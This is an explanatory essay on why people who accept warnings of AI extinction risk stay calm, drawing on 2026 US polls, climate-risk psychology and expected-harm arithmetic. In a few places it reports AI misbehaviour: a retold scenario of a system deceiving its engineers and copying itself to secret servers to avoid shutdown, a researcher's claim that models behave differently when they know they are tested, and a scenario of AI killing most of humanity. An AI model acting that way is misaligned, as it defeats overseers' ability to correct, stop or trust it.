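# Why advances in AI cause less concern than their size might warrant: habituation, normalisation and risk perception

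## The puzzle and the ideas needed to discuss it

Many people who accept that artificial intelligence (AI) may be dangerous carry on much as they did before. For example, an office worker in September 2026 reads over lunch that Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is a more than ten per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) She reasons that a man in his position has little to gain by saying so, and she believes the danger is real. Within the hour she asks a chatbot to help her with an email. Psychologists, campaigners and newspaper columnists have offered explanations for such behaviour, most of them taken from research on older dangers such as nuclear war and climate change.

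She is invented, but her story is familiar. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, describes the same sequence and says many of its readers probably went through it that week. Real people have told similar stories about themselves. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, accepts the warnings because he is no expert and sees no reason to disbelieve those who are. When the trainers at his gym brought up the end of the world, they decided within thirty seconds that everyone would be fine and sent him back to his exercises. "I did the shoulder presses," he writes. Brockes (2026), in *It's finally happened*, became alarmed about AI after reading a long magazine investigation, then typed one of her fears into ChatGPT. She found the reply sweet, witless and apparently harmless.

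*Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) uses a comparison with nuclear power to show why this is odd. If engineers found a way to make nuclear power cheap and abundant, but with a ten per cent chance of killing all human life in the next 50 years, Wiggins thinks most people would want to hold off. Hubinger's estimate for AI gives at least as large a chance within ten years, yet development continues.

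The comparison is a little unfair to the office worker. It concerns whether to build the technology at all, while she decides only whether to use it for an email, which changes the danger imperceptibly. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also described the current risks as low, so the chatbot she uses is not the system he was warning about. Her use of it is therefore weak evidence of anything. It seems stranger that she sleeps normally, never mentions the matter at dinner, and wants the same things from her government as she did the day before.

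People who reject the warnings can remain calm without contradicting themselves. A reader might, for example, agree with Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity. A psychological explanation of calm also doesn't show that the calm is a mistake, because a bias can reduce someone's fear of a danger that is in fact small. Campaigners sometimes overlook this, as PauseAI does, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Its page *The difficult psychology of existential risk* attributes much of the public's disbelief to denial and other coping mechanisms, which assumes that the danger is real.

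### Four things that "concern" can mean

Part of the puzzle is that "concern" can mean at least four things. *Stated concern* is what people say when a survey asks whether AI worries them. The office worker would tick "very concerned" and mean it. *Felt worry* is the emotion itself, which researchers can measure by its strength and frequency. She felt a jolt of worry at lunchtime, but not again until the next headline. *Priority* is how people rank an issue against others. If a pollster asked her what mattered most at the next election, she would talk about rent and hospitals. Robbins (2026) says in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that elites obsess over the end of the world while most people "have bigger problems". *Action* is what people do about their concern, and she has done nothing so far.

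Van der Linden (2017) made these distinctions for climate change in *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*, which proposed a "hierarchy of concern". A person may think climate change likely without thinking it serious, may think it serious without being concerned, and may express general concern without personally worrying or giving the issue a high priority. The hierarchy is a hypothesis, and people can skip levels. For example, an engineer may work full time on AI safety without feeling worried.

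*Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2020) compares how much harm people expect from climate change with how much they worry about it, using interviews with 44,387 people in 23 countries. On average, people rated their worry at 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "somewhat worried", and rated how bad the effects would be for people across the world at 6.80 on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation between the two was only 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The true link is probably stronger, because single survey questions measure both things crudely and this lowers the correlation, but a great many people evidently expect harm and do not worry much.

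Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found more generally that people's ratings of a risk correlated weakly with their worry about the same hazard. He describes the rating as an intellectual judgement and worry as an emotional reaction. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a survey of 122 risk experts and 150 other people, judgements of probability had a large effect on worry, and worry largely explained how much people wanted something done. The studies disagree about how closely judgement and feeling are linked, but the survey suggests that feeling matters because a danger that people merely acknowledge may not produce much demand for action.

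Each of the four is hard to measure for a different reason. People may not be candid about how concerned they are. The Hot or Cool Institute gives the example of oil executives, who may privately think the risks of climate change are high but cannot say so in public. Priority is easy to claim. Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 315 questionnaires for *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*. They point out that respondents can name an issue as the most important without giving anything up, so the answer does not show what they would sacrifice for it. For AI, a more demanding question would be whether someone would accept waiting several more years for a useful medical tool.

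People can accept that a risk is real without supporting action to reduce it. In *Attitudes to climate change risk*, Liu, Shryane and Elliot (2022) used a computer to sort respondents to a large British survey into groups with similar answers. They called three of the groups "Sceptical", "Concerned" and "Paradoxical". Members of the Paradoxical group acknowledged the effects of climate change but did not support measures to reduce them. Between 2012–2014 and 2018–2020 people moved, on balance, out of the Sceptical and Paradoxical groups and into the Concerned one, so the mismatch is not a fixed trait.

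It is also hard to say what action on AI would look like. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, discusses a video in which the historian Rutger Bregman tells viewers to panic and then advises them to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to people. Foster finds this advice ludicrous beside the prospect of armageddon. Another reading is that ordinary people can take only small actions however frightened they are, so modest behaviour is weak evidence of what they believe or feel.

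### Risk, expected harm and risk perception

In everyday speech a risk is any danger that may or may not come about. Risk analysts split the idea into two parts, the probability of a bad outcome and its severity. *Expected harm* is the one multiplied by the other:

expected harm = probability × severity

In PauseAI's example, a one per cent chance that all 8 billion people die comes to 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million expected deaths, the same figure as if 80 million people were certain to die. At ten per cent it is 800 million. Where several outcomes are possible, the analyst multiplies the probability of each by its number of deaths and adds the results. A ten per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and a separate one per cent chance of 100,000 deaths make 100 + 1,000, or 1,100 expected deaths. "Expected" is a term from probability theory and does not mean that anyone foresees exactly that number;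 in PauseAI's example, the danger kills either everybody or nobody.

The multiplication is easy, but the numbers that go into it are hard to estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. The ten per cent is therefore one informed person's judgement, and other informed people give very different figures.

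*Risk perception* is people's intuitive judgement of how dangerous something is. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* says that perceived risk can change over the issue-attention cycle, the rise and fall of public interest in a problem, even when neither the probability nor the severity of the risk has changed. The paper attributes this to salience, meaning how much the problem stands out at the time. Hubinger's statement did not make AI more dangerous, but it did give the office worker new information, so it was reasonable for her to raise her estimate of the risk. It would not be reasonable for her to lower it a month later merely because the headlines had moved on.

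Some researchers use the term more broadly. Liu and colleagues, following van der Linden, combine the perceived probability of climate change with people's emotional response to its consequences. A measure that combines judgement and feeling is useful for some purposes, but it cannot show whether one has changed without the other, which is the open question about AI.

### What is advancing, and what people fear from it

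An advance in AI is an increase in what AI systems can do, whether that means handling more kinds of task, making fewer mistakes, or working longer without a person's help. People who warn of catastrophe are mostly thinking of systems more capable than today's, especially *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task. SmarterArticles reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic the day before Hubinger's statement, accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

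The harms people fear from AI differ widely in scale. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that fears of job loss, invasions of privacy and loss of control are more common than fear of catastrophe. *Misuse* means that somebody uses AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. *Loss of control* means that a system pursues a goal against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot stop it. In one scenario that Brockes retells, a system deceives its engineers and copies itself to secret servers so that nobody can turn it off. Either misuse or loss of control might lead to extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk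 of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) reports that survey respondents in the United States and Europe express concern about privacy, jobs and human oversight even when they acknowledge benefits in medicine or transport. A single question about "AI" does not separate these concerns from each other or from the perceived benefits. Before Brockes read the investigation, she already worried about AI's effect on her household income and the job market her children would enter, but anything bigger seemed "fanciful". A pollster who asked only whether AI worried her could have recorded a yes both before and after she changed her mind.

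### A short history of the question

Writers asked why people stay calm in the face of catastrophe well before anyone asked it about AI. In the 1950s the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people had built weapons whose effects they could no longer imagine or feel. In the 1960s the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described "psychic numbing" among survivors of Hiroshima. Research on how the public judges hazards began in the 1970s, and Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* dates two major attempts to explain those judgements to the end of that decade.

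In the 2000s psychologists turned to climate change, and in 2006 Elke Weber asked why global warming did not yet scare people. Few people worldwide worried about it at that time, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Most people around the world are worried about climate change*, but by 2019 more than two-thirds saw it as a threat. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the puzzle was now why people who worried about climate change did so little about it.

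The literature on this question as it applies to AI starts in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied the psychology of bias to global catastrophes. In 2017 he published an essay on why no fire alarm would sound for AI. By the autumn of 2026, investment bloggers were discussing the question too.

### Three families of explanation

Some explanations hold that people understand the danger but never feel it. Wiggins argues that even a high probability can fail to move people when the risk seems abstract and remote, and that most people experience AI as something that makes daily life slightly easier. The essay *Beware your emotional firewall* gives a first-person political example. Its writer understood that a president might jail innocent opponents and thought it plausible, but "couldn't feel it" until it happened.

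Others hold that people do feel the danger at first, but that the feeling fades. A fifth warning shocks people less than the first, or a machine that seemed uncanny in spring is ordinary office equipment by winter. Meanwhile, the danger may have stayed the same or grown. Robbins's title, which refers to a boring apocalypse, describes this loss of alarm.

In the remaining family of explanations, people feel lasting concern but don't show it in what they say or do. Fear of ridicule may keep some quiet. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who recalled that admitting to worry was "almost dangerous from a career perspective". Others feel powerless or have no time. This silence can reinforce itself, because people who keep quiet look calm to one another. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) examines that possibility for climate change by asking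 people how they think others in their country see the threat.

The office worker's email is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure her worry at lunch and again some weeks later, and compare both measurements with what she did in between. If she never felt the danger, her worry is low from the start. If the feeling faded, her worry is high at lunch and low a month later, although her estimate of the danger has not changed. If she is hiding her worry or sees nothing she can do, it stays high but her daily routine doesn't change. A poll that questions each person once cannot distinguish these cases.

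## What people say, feel, rank and do about AI

Polls can show how common it is to be alarmed by AI and carry on as usual, as the office worker does, but not why people like her stay calm. The most detailed polling comes from the United States, where most people said in 2026 that AI worried them and large majorities wanted limits on it. But hardly any named it as the country's biggest problem. Pollsters seldom ask how much people worry from day to day, so that is largely unknown.

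### What people say

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in everyday life, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 per cent. Pew questioned 3,488 adults for the 2026 survey, on 22–28 June.

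Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the concerned share went from 38 to 52 per cent. It has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, although AI systems improved a great deal over the same three years. This plateau could be evidence that the public has got used to AI, but only limited evidence, because the question allows just three answers. A person who was uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

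The flat national average also hides opposite trends among younger and older adults. Among adults under 30, the share who are concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. 71 per cent now think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that Pew worded its first survey, in 2021, a little differently. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, which may explain some of the change since. But Roser compared five surveys by different organisations, each with its own wording, and in all of them more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In one, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026 how good or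 bad AI was for society. Seventeen per cent chose "extremely bad" and 2 per cent "extremely good".

Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac University, for instance, dials randomly generated phone numbers, and Pew recruits its panel mostly by writing to random addresses. People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. Pollsters can adjust such a panel to have the right share of women or graduates, but they cannot adjust for traits they never measured, and some members click through the questions without reading them. The results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll that Roser cites, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its random panel and got 3 per cent.

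Random selection has another advantage, which is that it lets pollsters calculate how far chance alone could move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is at most about 1/√*n*, or 3 percentage points for 1,100 people. (The true figure should fall within the margin in 95 samples out of 100.) In practice the margin is wider, because pollsters weight some answers more heavily than others to match the population. To compare two polls, one combines their margins:

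margin for a difference = √(first margin² + second margin²)

If two polls each have a margin of error of 4 points, their results must differ by nearly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many of the changes in opinion about AI that make headlines are smaller than that. Even a randomly selected sample can be unrepresentative, because many people refuse to take part and their views may differ from those of people who do.

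Pew asked about AI in daily life, while Quinnipiac asked directly about catastrophe: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people on 24–27 September.

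The 73 per cent total may include people who think the threat is unlikely, because the question was about a future system that "could potentially" threaten survival. Somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", so the 38 per cent who said "very" are better evidence of alarm. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

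In a survey of 2,140 US adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the survey on 24–28 September. Majorities in both parties thought the pace was too quick, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

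Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, compare the United States with 24 other countries and report that concern about AI is lower in many of them. In the American survey they cite, from June 2025, half of adults were more concerned than excited. The combination of high concern and little action may therefore be most puzzling in the United States. In countries where concern is lower, the first thing to explain may be why people are less concerned.

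### The warnings of September 2026

The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC interviews took place about two weeks after an unusually public warning from inside the AI industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Evan Hubinger, a colleague still at Anthropic, then supported him and gave the estimate that the office worker read over lunch.

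Coxon also said that models now know when somebody is testing them. He called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If he is right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, because a model might behave well only while it thinks it is under examination. By 10 September, Forlini (2026) writes in the business magazine Fortune, his post had more than 150 million views. (X counts a view each time the post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it was smaller.)

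Concern about AI was already high before September and seems to have been growing. Pew's 52 per cent dates from June. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, and 55 per cent said more harm and 34 per cent more good. Da Costa, in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which the concerned share rose from 68 to 73 per cent, and connects the rise with companies cutting staff.

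The polling evidence from after the warnings is mixed. YouGov published its 18–21 September poll of Americans under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Later that month, however, Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life and got practically the same result as in March, with 53 per cent expecting more harm and 34 per cent more good. A 2-point drop between samples of this size is well within the range of chance.

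Both results could be right. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about extinction, and a person might take that prospect more seriously without expecting AI to do her more harm in daily life. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its exact percentages are less reliable than Quinnipiac's. A change between two YouGov polls is more reliable than the percentage in either one, because whatever skews the panel probably skews it in a similar way each time.

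Even a clear rise in concern would be hard to attribute to Coxon's resignation alone. Hajdari (2026) reports on the Euronews site that Coxon left after a summer of failures to contain AI systems and amid a new push in Congress to ban superintelligence. Quinnipiac also introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. The best test would compare answers to the survival question from just before and just after 8 September, but there is no August figure to compare with Quinnipiac's. The safest reading is that most of the stated concern came before the warnings, which may then have added to it.

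### What people feel

Someone who tells a pollster that she is "very concerned" about human survival may lie awake over it or may rarely think about it, and the pollster records the same answer either way. Surveys that ask how strongly or how often people worry about AI are hard to find.

Quinnipiac's four grades of concern come closest to measuring how strong people's concern is, but the question is flawed because it mentions the end of humanity just before people answer. Pew asks how AI makes people "feel", but the answers only show whether concern outweighs excitement, so someone who is mildly worried and not excited is grouped with someone who is frightened. Other questions ask people to judge the risk. In YouGov's September poll, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, which a person can believe without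 feeling worried. Climate research by Gregersen and colleagues found a weak correlation between expected harm and worry, which is a reason not to infer worry from answers like these.

Forlini thinks that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", or at least that this is how it feels to a reporter who covers AI every day. Such a reporter sees far more reminders of the danger than most readers do. Even if the public did feel this way on the afternoon of 9 September, the feeling might not have lasted into the following week.

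Pollsters could easily write better questions, such as asking on how many of the past seven days a person worried about AI, and for how long. Psychologists also use experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random moments to record what they are thinking and feeling. Either method, repeated through the autumn of 2026, could have shown whether the September alarm lasted days or months. For now, the claim that people accept the danger but do not feel it rests on anecdote and analogies with other hazards.

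Even if Americans rarely worried about AI, that would not show that their response is muted. A homeowner may think about fire twice a year and still pay for insurance and check the smoke alarm. If Americans rarely thought about AI but had taken comparable precautions, there would be little to explain. The claim that their response is muted therefore depends heavily on the other two kinds of concern, where people must choose between AI and something else.

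### What people put first

Eight weeks after Coxon resigned, Americans voted in the midterm elections, which decide control of Congress. Throughout the autumn, pollsters had asked voters which issues mattered to them, and AI's rank depended greatly on how they asked.

Some pollsters let people rate each issue separately. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, who could call any number of issues important to their vote. It also reports an October Gallup poll that asked registered voters how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. Gallup's figure for AI is about the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that the economy and health care tied for first place in the October ratings.

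Other pollsters made people choose between issues. In a survey of voters for Puck (2026), a news company, respondents picked the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list. An open question, which offers no list, is the hardest test. Gallup (2026) regularly telephones a random sample of adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked people to name up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year.

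| Form of question | Date | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each issue: among the most important to your vote (AP-NORC, in EconoTimes) | 8–12 October 2026 | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Rate each issue: "extremely important" to your vote (Gallup, in EconoTimes and Khatib) | October 2026 | 30% (data centres) | Economy and health care, 50% each |
| Choose first and second from a list (Puck) | July 2026 | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
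| Open, most important problem (Gallup) | 1–19 July 2026 | under 0.5% (all technology) | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| Open, up to five problems (AP-NORC) | December 2025 | outside the top ten | Immigration, 44% |

The share of people who pick AI as an important issue falls from 35 per cent to almost nothing as polls make them choose more strictly between issues. In AP-NORC's October poll, the shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337 per cent, so the average respondent called more than three of those five issues important. Respondents could say AI mattered without giving up another issue. In Puck's survey, choosing AI meant passing over an issue such as groceries or political corruption, and very few people chose it.

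Far more people are alarmed about AI than rank it as their top issue. Thirty-eight per cent of adults told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about human survival, while 2 per cent of voters in Puck's July survey chose AI as the biggest issue. Even if all of that 2 per cent were also very concerned about survival, they would be only about one in twenty of the very concerned. The polls cover slightly different populations in different months, so the fraction is rough, but no plausible correction would make it large.

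The September warnings did not make AI a leading issue either. In Puck's surveys, its share of first choices was 1 per cent in April and 2 per cent in July. In Gallup's open question, the category for advances in computers and technology stood at 1 per cent in August and again in the autumn. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

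People may care more about AI than these numbers suggest. Open questions tend to bring out whatever is already on a person's mind, and people may mention AI under another name. A copywriter who expects to lose her job to a chatbot could well answer "jobs". Gallup also asks about the most important problem *today*, while many of those who fear AI most are thinking of systems that do not exist yet. Climate change ranks low too. In July only 1 per cent of Gallup's respondents named it or the environment, and in Puck's survey it got 6 per cent of first and second choices combined, compared with 4 per cent for AI. Dangers that unfold over years seem to rank low on such questions however serious they are.

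Midterm votes are a poor measure of worry about AI, because an issue can decide someone's vote only if the candidates differ on it or one side seems more competent. Labow reports that when AP-NORC asked in September which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent said they could trust neither. A voter who trusts neither party on AI might consider it the most serious issue of all and still choose a candidate based on something else, such as petrol prices.

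People sound much firmer on policy. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority in the government's approach to AI. In October, about eight in ten registered voters told the same pollster that lowering the cost of living should be among the next Congress's highest priorities, according to Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. The question on human control only compared goals within AI policy, so the similar figures don't show that people want Congress to give AI as much time as the cost of living.

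Quinnipiac came closer to asking people about a trade-off. Eighty-six per cent of its respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Given four options for how fast companies should go, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans prefer slowing AI to stopping it. Still, a delay to "AI development" is an abstract loss for most people, so it is easy to accept.

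Outside the United States, people usually name the economy as their country's most important problem. Gallup put the question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Americans were among the few who put politics first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). We should therefore expect a future technology to rank low almost anywhere, probably in large part because other worries compete with it.

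### What people do

People's most visible response to AI is to use it. Half of college graduates in the Reuters/Ipsos poll used AI tools regularly, and Quinnipiac observed in its March survey that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. McClain and Park report that most adults under 30 use chatbots, although this age group has become steadily more worried since 2024. They are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it.

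People can worry deeply about AI and still use chatbots, because someone who gives them up loses all the time they save her and barely reduces the risk. As a rough illustration, suppose that a boycott by 100 million people would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that each of them contributed equally. An office worker's share would be 0.01 ÷ 100,000,000, or one in ten billion. As protection for her own life, that is worth less than the minutes a chatbot saves her on a single email. If she counted all 8 billion lives equally, her share would be 0.8 expected deaths prevented, which is significant. But the boycott's size and effect are both invented, a company may not change its plans at all over one lost customer, and hardly anyone decides how to write an email this way.

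People can use AI heavily and still worry about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, graduates used AI the most and were also the most afraid of losing work to it. Da Costa suggests that understanding what AI can do makes people more anxious. Or graduates may do the kind of office work that chatbots handle best, which would give them the most reason both to use the tools and to fear them. Some may be learning to use AI because they expect employers to drop those who don't.

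How people use AI may be more informative than whether they use it. Only 21 per cent of AP-NORC's respondents had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. This reluctance might reflect distrust or, equally, habit, since many voters already have newspapers, relatives and party labels to guide them.

Political action should be a better sign of concern than avoiding AI, because it aims to change the rules for everyone. Someone who thinks it pointless to give up AI on her own could still sensibly write to her representative. The push in Congress to ban superintelligence shows that some politicians think the issue is worth their time. It is much less clear how many ordinary people have protested, given money or contacted an official about AI, because pollsters mostly ask for opinions.

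The strongest popular resistance in the 2026 polls is to data centres. EconoTimes reports that 72 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21 per cent supported one. It quotes Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac's business school as saying, "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." A proposed data centre has a scheduled planning hearing where worried residents can object. But people might oppose one because of noise, water use or their electricity bills without having a view on whether AI could cause extinction, and telling a pollster they oppose it is much easier than attending the hearing.

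Changing careers is a bigger sacrifice than any other response short of devoting one's whole life to the cause. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, Axios reports, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he urged other staff to rethink their work. Axios counts him among several insiders who have issued such warnings. People like him have unusual knowledge and options, and most workers cannot express their fear of AI by resigning from a company that builds it. Counting the students who turned down jobs at AI companies, or the employees who left without posting about it, would give better evidence of how much worry changes careers than one famous resignation does.

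## What proportionate concern would be

The claim that people under-react to AI rests on three premises, which those who make it seldom spell out:

1. The expected harm from AI is large.
2. Concern should grow with expected harm.
3. People's actual concern falls short of what that harm calls for.

*Proportionate concern* is concern that rises and falls with expected harm, as far as the evidence lets anyone estimate it. Any one premise can be false even if the others are true. Wiggins, for example, declines to discuss whether the extinction estimates are reasonable and asks only why they don't frighten people. But if the estimates are far too high, people's lack of fear may need little explanation.

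### How large the expected harm is

The office worker has read that AI may well kill her within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, she has to survive it ten times in a row, so

(1 − yearly risk)¹⁰ = 1 − ten-year risk

A ten-year risk of 10 per cent is therefore about 1 per cent a year. For comparison, roughly 40,000 of the some 340 million people in the United States die on the roads in a typical recent year, which is about 0.012 per cent, or 1 in 8,500. The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks. Its last column multiplies the yearly risk by the 8 billion people alive today.

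| Chance of extinction in ten years | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with US roads | Expected deaths a year, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 95 | about 90 times | 84 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 9 times | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | slightly lower | 800,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1 million | less than a hundredth | 8,000 |

If the probability were 10 per cent, AI would be far more dangerous to the office worker than anything else she is likely to face before old age. At 0.1 per cent it would be slightly less dangerous than traffic, and hardly anyone thinks drivers are complacent if they don't lie awake worrying about crashes. But the expected deaths would still come to 800,000 a year. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and governments license drivers, inspect cars and rebuild junctions to reduce that number. So at 0.1 per cent, it could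 be reasonable for citizens to stay calm while governments work hard to reduce the risk.

The calculation spreads the danger evenly over the decade, but people who fear AI expect most of it to come from later, more capable systems. On that view, this year's risk could be far below 1 per cent and a later year's far above. The table also leaves out everyone not yet born. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that extinction would prevent all the human life that might otherwise have followed until the sun burns out. Counting those lives gives a vastly larger expected harm from the same probability.

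Benthall's main complaint concerns the probability itself. He treats risk as a product of three things:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability that the dangerous event happens, exposure is the value of whatever lies in its path, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. For a flood, an engineer can say how high the water might rise and which houses stand below that level. For extinction by AI, the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague. It is hard to judge whether 10 per cent is too high for an event that nobody has described.

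People outside the industry may also misunderstand what the number means. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane or a drug. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that giving any number is misleading because it implies expertise. Journalists hear 10 per cent from the head of a safety team and take it for an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting human extinction.

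Estimates of the risk from AI can change a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Such a large change is a reason to doubt the method behind the estimates, but even the lower figure is much higher than the risk anyone would accept from an airline.

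Gold's objection applies equally to confident low estimates, since nobody has a record of correctly predicting that a new kind of intelligence would be harmless. Suppose the office worker is 80 per cent sure that Hubinger is wrong, and thinks the risk is nil if he is. Her own estimate should then be 0.2 × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent. To get down to 0.1 per cent, the risk from road traffic, she would have to be 99 per cent sure. But the same reasoning would work for a crank who announced a 10 per cent chance of doom, so how much weight she gives the number has to depend on the evidence behind it.

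### The cases for and against a large danger

Nobody can measure the probability directly, so the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) looks at whose forecasts have come true. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, he contrasts sceptics who sound sensible but keep being wrong with alarmists who sound mad but keep being right. His main example of a sceptic is Ed Zitron, a commentator who called generative AI a dead end in 2024. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong.

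Bregman's main alarmist is Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and in 2030 kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Bregman writes that the world is now five months ahead of the scenario. As evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, he cites Anthropic's figures showing that the share of its AI research tasks led by its own AI rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

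This is a good reason to trust Kokotajlo on what AI will be able to do, and Bregman himself grants that the alarmists "have been right about AI capabilities". It is a weaker reason to trust him on whether AI will kill people, because the date for that part of the scenario has not arrived. A person could have foreseen the speed of modern cars and still badly misjudged the number of crashes. The choice of Zitron also makes the contrast look clearer than it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who considers extinction a real possibility, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, which has adopted AI aggressively, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55 per cent, and that Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

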